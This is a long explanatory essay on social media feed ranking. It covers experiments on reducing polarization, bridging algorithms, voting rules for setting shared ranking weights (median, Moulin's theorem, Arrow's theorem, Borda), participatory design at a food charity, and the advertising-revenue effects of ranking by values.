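- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied expectations, such as a well-known liberal who is sceptical about immigration.
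- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted articles on subjects the user already followed, from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The researchers combined two questions into an index of affective polarization, asking how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they would be with friends from each. They also asked whether people had recently had good or bad experiences on each platform, such as learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world. The table gives these two results in standard deviations and time use in minutes a day. Asterisks mark differences from the control group that are significant at the 5% level.

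| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
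| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The change in the gap narrowly misses the usual level of statistical significance, though the change in the index reaches it. Roughly half the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

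People also became slightly more trusting in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for it, or knowledge of the news, which *Add News* was meant to improve.

People reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*, which both showed them posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued.

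### How far to trust the pooled result

Stray and colleagues announced in advance that they would combine the five rankers. Combining them makes a small effect easier to detect and shows whether informed redesign can reduce polarization at all. But no platform can install the average of five rankers, and the five had quite different effects. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute a day but did not significantly change time on Facebook, whereas three of the other rankers did.

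The combined time figures look wrong, or at least need explaining. They almost exactly match the figures for the first two rankers alone. A plain average of all five would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the combined figures, but the increase on X is less than half as large.

The researchers also tested ten main outcomes. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, one among the ten wouldn't be surprising, and the polarization result isn't strong enough to rule this out. It is somewhat reassuring that all five rankers had effects in the same direction and that the result agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because Piccardi and colleagues measured the change in warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the change in the gap between the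 parties.

About 62% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This seems to have had little effect on the main result, since polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032). But the worse experiences were concentrated among Democrats, so a more balanced sample might have reported fewer of them.

The restriction to desktop computers probably matters more. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and participants spent under nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browsers it could alter. Someone might have read a calmer feed on a computer and then spent much longer on the usual one on a phone. Stray and colleagues reasonably think the effects would be larger if a platform changed its ranking everywhere. Still, people who use social media on a desktop and agree to let researchers record their use for months may differ from everyone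 else in ways that are hard to guess. The researchers contacted over 250,000 people to find their sample, and only 3,739 answered the final survey.

### Earlier experiments that found no effect

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. They put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from sources that agreed with the user. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarization. Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched nearly 5,000 X users between the ranked and chronological feeds, which seemed to shift political opinions but did not change polarization either.

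One explanation is that these experiments changed the wrong thing. Putting the newest posts first stops rewarding engagement, but it favors people who post often, and they may be just as contemptuous as the people who get the most replies. Showing users fewer posts from their own side may expose them to more insults from the other. Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too diffuse, and they targeted hostile posts directly. On this view, a feed's effects depend on which posts it moves up or down, and much less on whether its ranking is "algorithmic".

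The platform may matter too. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the experiment began, the fall in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. That fits the null results from Facebook. The loss of significance could also be due to the smaller sample, which makes a real effect harder to detect, but that wouldn't explain why the estimate nearly halved.

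The targeted approach seems more promising than chronological order, though the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Michael Bernstein, for example, worked on the experiments by Jia and colleagues, those by Piccardi and colleagues, and the Challenge. A team with no stake in the idea should repeat the work, ideally in a country with more than two main parties.

### How bridging works

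Demoting hostile posts requires someone to define hostility. Bridging avoids some of this by asking which posts people on both sides approve of. *Diverse Approval* did it in these steps:

1. A classifier finds the political and social posts in the feed.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat would find each candidate replacement, and does the same for the average Republican.
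3. The lower of the two numbers becomes the post's bridging score.
4. Posts that score at least 3 go into a pool, and the system prefers those with higher scores.
5. Posts from the pool replace the political posts in the feed.

A bridging score differs from ordinary popularity because it takes the lower of the two groups' ratings. Suppose a joke about a Republican senator gets 5 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans, and a report on a repaired bridge gets 3 from each. The joke has the higher average, 3.5 to 3, but the report has the higher bridging score, 3 to 2. The same rule would rank a fairly accurate and fairly polite post above one that is very accurate but rude and one that is very polite but inaccurate.

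The best-known working example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It works out who tends to disagree from their past ratings, without asking which party they support, and discounts approval that a shared outlook would explain.

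Community Notes uses ratings from real people, and only to decide whether a note appears. *Diverse Approval* relied on predictions of what people would approve of, which its designers didn't systematically check. This may be why it had the smallest effect on polarization of the five rankers. The first two rankers have "bridging" in their names, but they score a post's tone rather than whether opponents like it. The Challenge's results therefore support promoting civil posts and demoting toxic ones more than they support bridging in the strict sense.

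Bridging can fail even when its predictions are accurate, because the two largest groups may agree on something false or share a prejudice against a third. A post by a member of a small religious minority about how both parties ignore that minority might get a low score from each side and never appear.

### Who decides what is divisive

Every ranker in these experiments reflects political judgements. *Challenging Stereotypes* excluded posts near either end of a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, so it treated political moderation as a mark of quality. Jia's measure counts opposition to bipartisan cooperation as anti-democratic, although people sometimes refuse to compromise for good reasons.

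Defenders reply that no ranking is neutral, and that written criteria at least let outsiders find mistakes, such as the missing rating for calm support of violence. This is a good argument for publishing the criteria, but it doesn't show that they are fair. The finding that Democrats and Republicans respond to them alike doesn't show this either, because a rule could make both groups feel equally warmer toward each other while suppressing one group's posts more often.

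Justified anger is the harder problem. The Challenge's classifier for moral outrage detects anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's moral standards. A post by a mother who blames the police for her son's death in custody would fit this definition, and the classifier cannot determine whether her accusation is true.

The designers limited the penalty for angry posts. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* adds up to 1/6 to a post's score for compassion and subtracts only up to 1/18 for moral outrage. But it also subtracts up to 1/18 each for scapegoating and alienation, and the researchers found that the scores for outrage, scapegoating and alienation tend to rise together, so an angry post could lose everything it gained for compassion. Piccardi and colleagues moved a post down only if it expressed four of the eight attitudes, so anger alone wasn't enough, and they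 didn't delete posts. A campaigner who believes the other party is dismantling voting rights might still meet that threshold by expressing hostility, distrust, a wish to keep her distance and opposition to compromise.

Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, which is the right aim. A platform could test whether its classifier achieves this by running it on the speeches and pamphlets of protest movements that most people now admire, and counting how many it would have demoted.

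### Are the effects too small to matter?

A fall of 1.5 degrees in a gap of 40 is very small. Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the fall reverses about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger but doesn't change its size. They also cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization lowered it by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of those were single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it in place.

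One would also expect small average effects from the example of the 100 users, where each decision harmed any one person by only 0.05 but many such harms added up. But this defence works only if the thing being measured harms somebody. The experiments measured how users feel about their opponents, not how they treat them, and scholars disagree about whether such feelings weaken support for democratic rules. The Challenge found no change in support for violence.

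The effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking. People who see less contempt might share less of it, and politicians and journalists might write fewer insults if insults stopped gaining them an audience. A browser extension can't test this, because creators have no reason to change their habits for a few thousand scattered readers. A platform could test it by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions but not in others, then comparing what people in the two groups of regions post and read.

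## Setting one set of weights for many people

To change the ranking for everyone in a region, a platform needs one set of weights for people who want different things. Giving every user a full set of sliders doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose the defaults, which many people will never change, and decide how far the sliders can move. A weight meant to protect people from each other's choices also won't work if each of them can switch it off.

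The company that runs a feed usually sets the weights. Bernstein and colleagues suggest moving towards "a combination of democratic participation and a bill of rights", which would presumably let people vote on the weights within limits that no vote could override. They don't specify how to count the votes, and the method can greatly change the result.

### The mean and the median

Suppose three users have to agree on one default weight for tradition, from −1 to 1. Amir wants 0, Beth wants 0.2 and Carla wants 0.9. The mean is 0.37, and the median, or middle value, is 0.2.

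The mean reflects how strongly Carla feels, which seems fair to her, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Amir thinks 0.37 is too high, and if he reports −1 instead of 0, he gets almost exactly what he wanted.

| What the users report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest (0, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| Amir exaggerates (−1, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Carla exaggerates too (−1, 0.2, 1) | 0.07 | 0.2 |

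Beth can then bring the mean to 0.2, the weight she prefers, by reporting 0.6. All three have now lied, and the weight is the same as the median of their honest reports would have been.

Under the median, nobody gains by lying. If Amir reports −1, the result stays at 0.2. He could change it only by reporting more than 0.2, which would move it further from what he wants. The same is true in reverse for Carla, and Beth already gets the 0.2 she wants.

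On a platform with a million voters, one person's lie moves the mean by at most 0.000002, so most people wouldn't bother lying. Organised groups are a bigger worry, especially if turnout is low. If 20,000 people vote and 2,000 who want 0 agree to report −1, the mean drops by 0.1. Using the median would limit the effect of this kind of exaggeration, but 2,000 fake accounts could still move the median by adding ballots.

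The median's main fault is that it can give a bare majority everything it wants. If 51 of 100 users want a weight of −1 and 49 want 1, the median is −1 and the mean is −0.02.

### Moulin's result

An economist's theorem shows how to soften the median without rewarding lies. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered votes that meet two conditions:

1. The options lie along a line, as the possible values of a single weight do.
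2. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point and likes the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction.

Moulin studied voting rules in which each person reports only her favourite point. He proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof (nobody can get a better result by misreporting), anonymous (it makes no difference who cast which ballot) and efficient (no other option would suit someone better without suiting anyone else worse), it takes the median of the real ballots and a smaller number of fixed ones.

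The fixed ballots let a community choose how cautious the rule should be. With three voters there can be two of them:

| Fixed ballots | Result for 0, 0.2 and 0.9 | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.2 | Cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Keep the weight at 0 unless all three voters want to move it the same way |
| −1 and −1 | 0 | Let the lowest real ballot win |
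| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | Let the highest real ballot win |
| −⅓ and ⅓ | 0.2 | Give minorities more influence in a divided vote |

Spreading the fixed ballots evenly, as in the last row, helps the 49 users who lost everything. With 100 voters and 99 evenly spread fixed ballots, the result is −0.02, the same as the mean. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, identify this as the proportional rule. When everyone wants one extreme or the other, the result divides the range in proportion to their numbers. A platform using this rule would have to explain why it counts 99 ballots that no user cast, but it seems the best of these rules for setting one weight.

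The ordinary median is also attractive because, with single-peaked preferences, it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority vote against each of the others. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) traces this result to Duncan Black's work in 1948. In a vote between 0.2 and 0.37, for example, Amir and Beth would outvote Carla.

Preferences aren't always single-peaked. The same paper gives the example of a prison, which people want as far from their own home as possible, so each person has a least favourite point and prefers options further from it in either direction. Similarly, a feed's user might enjoy thorough political coverage or none at all, but hate the occasional argument that a middling weight would bring.

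### Deciding one value at a time

A platform could take a separate median for each value. Suppose the three users now vote on three weights:

| | Caring | Tradition | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Beth | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deciding each value separately produced the weights (1, 1, 1), and a feed with those weights demotes nothing. No user asked for that, since each wanted the feed to show less of something and they disagreed only about what.

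This may still be a tolerable compromise, because each user gets two of the three weights she asked for, while either of the other users' settings would give her only one. But it is a bad result if the users mainly complained that the feed had too much of everything, because it doesn't fix the one problem they all agreed on.

Taking the mean doesn't help. It gives each value a weight of one third, but the feed stays the same because only the ratios between weights matter. If the formula also includes engagement at a fixed weight, the smaller weights do change the feed, but only by making engagement count for more.

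The guarantee against lying also weakens when people vote on several weights. Jennings and colleagues extend the median rules to several dimensions for separable preferences, where a person's favourite weight for one value doesn't depend on the weights of the others. Preferences over slider settings often aren't separable. A user who wants caring to count twice as much as achievement needs a caring weight of 0.8 if the group sets achievement to 0.4, but only 0.4 if the group sets it to 0.2. She therefore has to guess how the others will vote on achievement before she can choose her caring weight.

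### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The users could vote on complete sets of weights instead. Suppose each user likes their own set best, Amir ranks Beth's second, Beth ranks Carla's second, and Carla ranks Amir's second. Then Amir's set beats Beth's, Beth's beats Carla's, and Carla's beats Amir's, each by two votes to one, so no set beats both of the others. If the platform holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining set, it can determine the final winner by choosing which two sets to compare first.

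Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that better vote-counting can't completely solve this kind of problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- Its group ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
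- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put C.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

A shared feed is a group ranking, so the theorem applies to a platform that builds one from its users' rankings of posts. The platform has to choose which condition to give up. A common choice is the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule with two voters, one of whom ranks three options a, b, c and the other b, c, a. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, so b gets 3, a gets 2 and c gets 1.

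Removing option c, however, makes a and b tie, even though neither voter has changed their mind about them. The Borda rule therefore violates the fourth condition. In a feed, where posts come and go all day, adding or removing one post could make two unrelated posts swap places. Most users could tolerate this flaw.

Arrow's theorem leaves room for people to choose weights together. If they vote on a single weight and their preferences are single-peaked, the first condition no longer has to hold in full and the median works. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging the numbers people report, though averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. Leaving the decision to a chief executive would satisfy the first four conditions but break the fifth, so the theorem doesn't support that either.

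### A food charity where models voted

Lee and colleagues tried the Borda rule on decisions at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers and has volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose each donation's recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the charity had to decide how to weigh fairness against distance.

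Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, recipients, volunteers and donors:

1. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and how recently each had received food. A program learned the person's weights from the answers.
2. Many also wrote their own scoring rules.
3. Fifteen people compared the two versions and chose the one that represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rules.
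4. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the possible recipients and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, giving an average of 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were three staff and six donors, one staff member's model counted about eight times as much as one donor's. Nearly all participants, including the donors, thought donors should have the least say or tie for the least, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Because the shares were averages, participants could have shifted them by exaggerating their answers.

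The researchers tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients who got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

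The model did better than the staff on both fairness and distance, so the feared trade-off didn't appear. But this is weak evidence that voting produced the improvement. On a busy day each staff member placed more than 100 donations, and they tended to remember the same recipients, so almost any program might have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random reduced inequality to 32. The researchers didn't compare the combined model with one designed by the staff alone, which would have isolated the effect of including everyone else.

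The interviews show the effects of participation more clearly. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but found that many didn't. Several participants came to appreciate how hard the staff's decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Participants generally found the Borda rule fair, though three had trouble thinking of an alternative.

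Of the 23 participants, only 15 finished every individual session, and nearly all were white. The people who eat the food took no part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. A social network would find it much harder to include everyone a feed affects. It could ask a few thousand randomly chosen users to train models and use them to set the default ranking, but it would still need to decide how many votes to give creators or people who don't use the network.

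How the researchers asked also influenced the answers. One employee prioritised fairness when she wrote rules, but prioritised travel time and the date of the last donation when she compared particular organisations. She kept the second version because it matched how she worked. Likewise, a platform that asked its users for principles might get a different default from one that asked them to compare pairs of posts.

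### The forums Meta has run

Meta has consulted large groups of people through Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, discusses the subject using briefing materials and advice from experts, and then answers again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the question, which is an advantage over a quick vote by whoever turns up.

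In the forum described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024), 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users. Participants in an October 2024 forum discussed AI agents that act on a user's behalf, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, another 550 people in the United States and India discussed wearable AI devices, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

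None of these forums was about how to rank a feed. The closest examples were earlier pilots, mentioned in Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), on what Meta should do about misleading posts on climate change. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run the pilots and some of the forums, concluded that the pilots were "feasible to run" and produced usable recommendations. That seems believable, but the consultancy was assessing its own work for a client.

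Meta doesn't have to follow the recommendations. In 2022 it promised to publish the results of its next forum and explain what it would do about them, and Meta now says it will periodically report how each forum affects its decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale for judging such arrangements:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | A public process informs the company's decision |
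| 2 | The company fixes in advance how it will accept or reject the public's proposals |
| 3 | The company commits itself to adopting the result |
| 4 | An outside process regularly makes binding decisions |

Meta's forums appear to be at level 1. The paper puts the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation, at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts but at level 1 for its policy advice. It also notes that the board was not designed to represent the public. So Meta has given up some control over individual posts but much less over general rules, which include ranking weights.

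### Proposals for voting on a feed

As of October 2026, no large platform appears to have let its users jointly set the weights of a live feed. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes communal feeds that groups would design around shared values, and a "daily algorithm ballot" in which users would vote on temporary priorities such as more local news. A bad result would last only a day, so the ballot would be a fairly safe experiment. But few people would vote every day, and those who did would probably be the most political or the best organised. A random panel that changed each month might represent users better.

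*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems built from many people's contributions could use Borda voting, as the food charity did, though the paper's own systems were run centrally.

The closest working model comes from public budgeting. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), residents vote online on the allocation rule before it is used to distribute money. They decide how much of the budget should follow individual votes, how much should follow community goals, and how much weight each goal gets. A platform could similarly ask its users how much of the feed should follow personal settings and which shared values should govern the rest.

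### Limits based on what everyone else wants

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose another way for the group to constrain the individual. Users would keep their sliders, but they could change how common a value is in their feeds only within a range based on the whole population. Suppose that, if everyone chose freely, the user at the 10th percentile would see two posts about tradition in every twenty, and the user at the 90th would see eight. A platform that used these percentiles as limits would show at least two such posts in every twenty to someone who set tradition to −1, and no more than eight to someone who set it to 1.

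A limit is meant to stop people from shutting out values they don't share. Someone who never sees a post by a person who values tradition may find it harder to understand a neighbour who does, and people who vote on the same laws arguably need to know something about each other's reasons. A limit also requires less agreement than a single set of weights, because most people can still have roughly the feed they want.

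There is little evidence that the limits would achieve this. In the experiments on polarization, neither showing people less from their own side nor inserting posts that defied political stereotypes made a significant difference. Forcing someone to see two posts a day about tradition might only annoy them.

The limits would also affect far more people in total than they do on any one value. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile overrides the wishes of a fifth of users on each value. With 19 values, if people's wishes for each were unrelated, about 99% of users would hit at least one limit. Even a range from the 1st to the 99th percentile would affect about a third. People's values are related, so the true figures would be lower, but the limits would still restrain more than a few people with extreme wishes.

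If the majority's tastes set the minimum and maximum weight that users can give each value, minorities would be affected most. A member of a small religious community might want most of her feed to reflect tradition, but the maximum would prevent this because other people want less of it, even though her reading habits harm nobody. A man who has left a strict religious family might want no such posts, but the minimum would mean the platform still showed him some.

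The range also depends on the population used to calculate it. If the platform used today's engagement feeds, it would treat their abundance of pleasure and novelty as normal. A worldwide range would give large countries the most influence, while national ranges would make it easier for a government to demand a change. An authoritarian state could require a high minimum for obedience to rules and a low maximum for independent thinking, and describe both as protection against isolation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that governments or platforms could use value ranking to force values on people.

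A narrower version would be easier to defend. The platform could cap only content with good evidence of harm to others, such as political contempt, and set no minimums. To expose users to other people's values, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest bridging as an alternative, in which the system looks for posts that express a value the user doesn't share but that many people still appreciate. The man who left his family's religion might then see a post about a village restoring its old church bells, and he could scroll past it.

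## What ranking by values costs or earns a platform

A platform that earns its money from advertising might never cap political contempt in its feeds, even if most of its users would like it to. A calmer feed may lead people to scroll less and see fewer ads, but it may also keep them on the network for years longer and so show them more ads overall. On revenue alone, the company has a reason to rank by values only if the gain from people staying longer outweighs the loss from less scrolling.

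### How a ranking change reaches revenue

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, report that advertising brings in over 97% of Meta's revenue. For a company like that, the income from a feed is roughly:

ad revenue = users × items each user sees × share of items that are ads × price per ad

In the recorded Facebook feeds, about one item in eight was an ad. At that rate, a user who scrolls past 80 items a day sees about ten ads. If advertisers pay $7 per thousand ads shown, the platform earns about 7 cents a day from her, or about $25 a year.

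A gripping feed raises the number of items a user sees in one visit, but return visits matter over a longer period, since a user who deletes the app brings in no revenue. The price advertisers pay depends on how well the ads suit the user, and perhaps on whether they mind appearing beside an insult. Creators affect revenue more slowly. If a new ranking halves a comedian's audience, he may post less or move to another network, and then the feed has less to offer everyone.

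A platform sets its share of ads directly, and users hardly react to it. In an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide 82% of the ads some of them would have seen, and time on the site rose by only 6%. On those figures, a platform whose users scrolled 5% less could make up the lost ads by showing about 5% more per item, with little further drop in use. But the extra ads might sell for less, and a platform that could profit from more ads has probably added them already.

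People reacted more when the ads suited them less. Another group saw the usual number of ads, but Facebook had picked them for other people, and in the long run this group spent 13% less time on the site. This gives platforms a commercial reason to learn their users' values. For example, when a woman turns up the slider for protecting nature, she also tells advertisers what they might sell her.

### Why a short test can pick the wrong ranking

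Companies say little in public about how they test rankings. The fullest account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. A company typically shows a change to some users for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. To judge a team's work, it compares other users with a holdout group that gets none of the new features for six to twelve months.

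The two tests could disagree. In a hypothetical example, each user sees 100 items a day under the old ranking, and 3% of users leave every month. Under the new ranking, each user sees 95 items a day, and 2% leave every month.

| Time since the change | Items seen per day for each original user, old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| Five months | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| One year | 69.4 | 74.5 |

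A two-week test would show a loss of about 4.5%, and the company would probably reject the new ranking. A year later the new ranking would have been ahead by 7%, although it would have needed most of that year to make up the items it lost at the start. The gain doesn't show up in the short test because so few people leave within two weeks under either ranking. People are also slow to change their habits. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research that people take about three months to respond to a change in a platform.

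Even a long test can miss how creators would respond to a change made for everyone. If 1% of users get a calmer feed, a creator who writes insults loses almost none of his audience, so he carries on. He might change his style or leave if all users got it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, in which people spent less time on the platform, measured only how viewers responded.

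A company can't calculate which ranking weights would keep the most users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this would take so many large, long experiments that platforms can try only a few of the possible combinations. Past records are easier to use, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in ways the records leave out. Even a company that cared only about its profit in five years wouldn't know how much weight to give a reply.

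### What platform staff had learned by 2024

The workshop's organisers drafted 20 claims, and the participants spent eight hours arguing over them. The claims about revenue mostly deal with retention, meaning whether people keep coming back.

| Claim | Public evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform better than chronological order | Several randomised tests, some of them lasting months or years | Strong, for viewers |
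| Giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention | One test at Facebook and one at YouTube | Suggestive |
| Active engagement, such as a long comment, matters more for retention than passive engagement | YouTube's report that adding watch time to clicks in 2012 cut clicks at first and later raised retention | Weak |
| Predicting survey answers and ranking by them can raise retention | None that is clear, though several platforms reported it at the workshop | Outsiders can't check it |
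| Ranking changes seldom shift well-being or polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months | Several large experiments | Strong for short-run averages, but not for society as a whole |

A quality score here rates a post, for instance as clickbait or spam, regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed several such scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group.

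If either company had stopped its test after three or four weeks, it would have concluded that junk was good for business. But these are only two cases, and neither comes with a figure for the long-run gain. The two-year result comes from a journalist's book and the YouTube result from an executive's account. Companies also have more reason to talk about cases where ranking by values helped their business.

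There is even less evidence on surveys. Five of the seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts, and several said that at least one of their models for predicting the answers was associated with better retention, though other models weren't. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which is low. Cunningham and colleagues say in their abstract that such surveys can increase retention, but in the body of the paper they say they know of no clear public evidence for this. Several of them worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, so they may know more than they could publish.

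They also describe a worrying way to use surveys meant to bring users' values into a feed. A platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Former employees have said that Facebook picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The demotion may have been a good idea anyway, but users hadn't really chosen it.

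Nobody appears to have published a retention test of a feed ranked by value scores. The closest comparison is ranking by quality scores, but it is imperfect because most people agree that they don't want spam, while they disagree about values such as tradition.

### Hiding toxic posts

Some of the economists who ran the advertising experiment had already tested the effects of hiding toxic content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022) recruited 742 people who used social media heavily on a computer. After two weeks of observation, a browser extension began hiding posts and comments that about three in ten readers would probably call toxic. It did this for about half of the participants, chosen at random, and over the next six weeks hid about 7% of what they would have seen.

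| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time | −9.2% | No significant change | −6.8% |
| Ads per day | −27% | −5.7% (significant only at the 10% level) | No data |

The number of ads shown on Facebook fell by much more than the time people spent there. People scrolled past about a quarter fewer posts in the main feed, where Facebook puts its ads. The researchers estimated that the two companies lost $440 at 2022 prices across all users in the experiment, or roughly 60 cents per user.

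The loss held steady throughout the six weeks, which counts against the idea that users grow to like a calmer feed. But six weeks falls between YouTube's bad result at three weeks and its good one at three months, so the experiment can't rule out a later recovery. The extension also only removed posts. A platform that demoted toxic posts could look for the best replacements, which would presumably reduce the loss.

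People who used the sites less weren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people would want extra pay to read hateful posts again, but not posts that merely contained swearing.

A later study suggests that a calmer feed may not always serve its user. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, again for six weeks. They hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group, and hid either nothing or a random share of posts from the comparison groups. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, and increased loneliness. Hiding random posts had no such effect.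 The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by friends and acquaintances, and the researchers suggest that hiding a friend's rant also hides what the friend is upset about. They propose labeling such posts and letting the reader decide. The finding needs replication, since the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down without any detectable effect on well-being.

The effect on use depends heavily on how a platform changes the ranking. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, some of whom got random posts in place of the usual ranking. Those who did saw 27% less toxic content but used the app 35% less overall, as one would expect when posts aren't matched to people's tastes. More careful changes, such as those in the Challenge, have reduced use far less. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic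 content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky in which a more varied feed contained less contentious material than a feed ranked by engagement, and people still had a good experience. That doesn't show that a platform would keep its revenue, though.

### Fewer notifications

The clearest published example of a short-term loss that became a gain is a Facebook experiment with notifications. Facebook sent some users only the few most relevant ones, and at first these users spent less time on Facebook. Its analysts continued the experiment for a year, and use gradually recovered. By the end, these users were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number of notifications. The analysts' account survives in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes it at length but gives no figures.

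Instagram has had similar results over shorter or unstated periods. Meta (2022) reported that it had cut the number of notifications substantially with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a newer system that sends fewer, more varied notifications, of which people tap a larger share. That increase is weak evidence by itself, because dropping notifications that nobody taps raises the share automatically.

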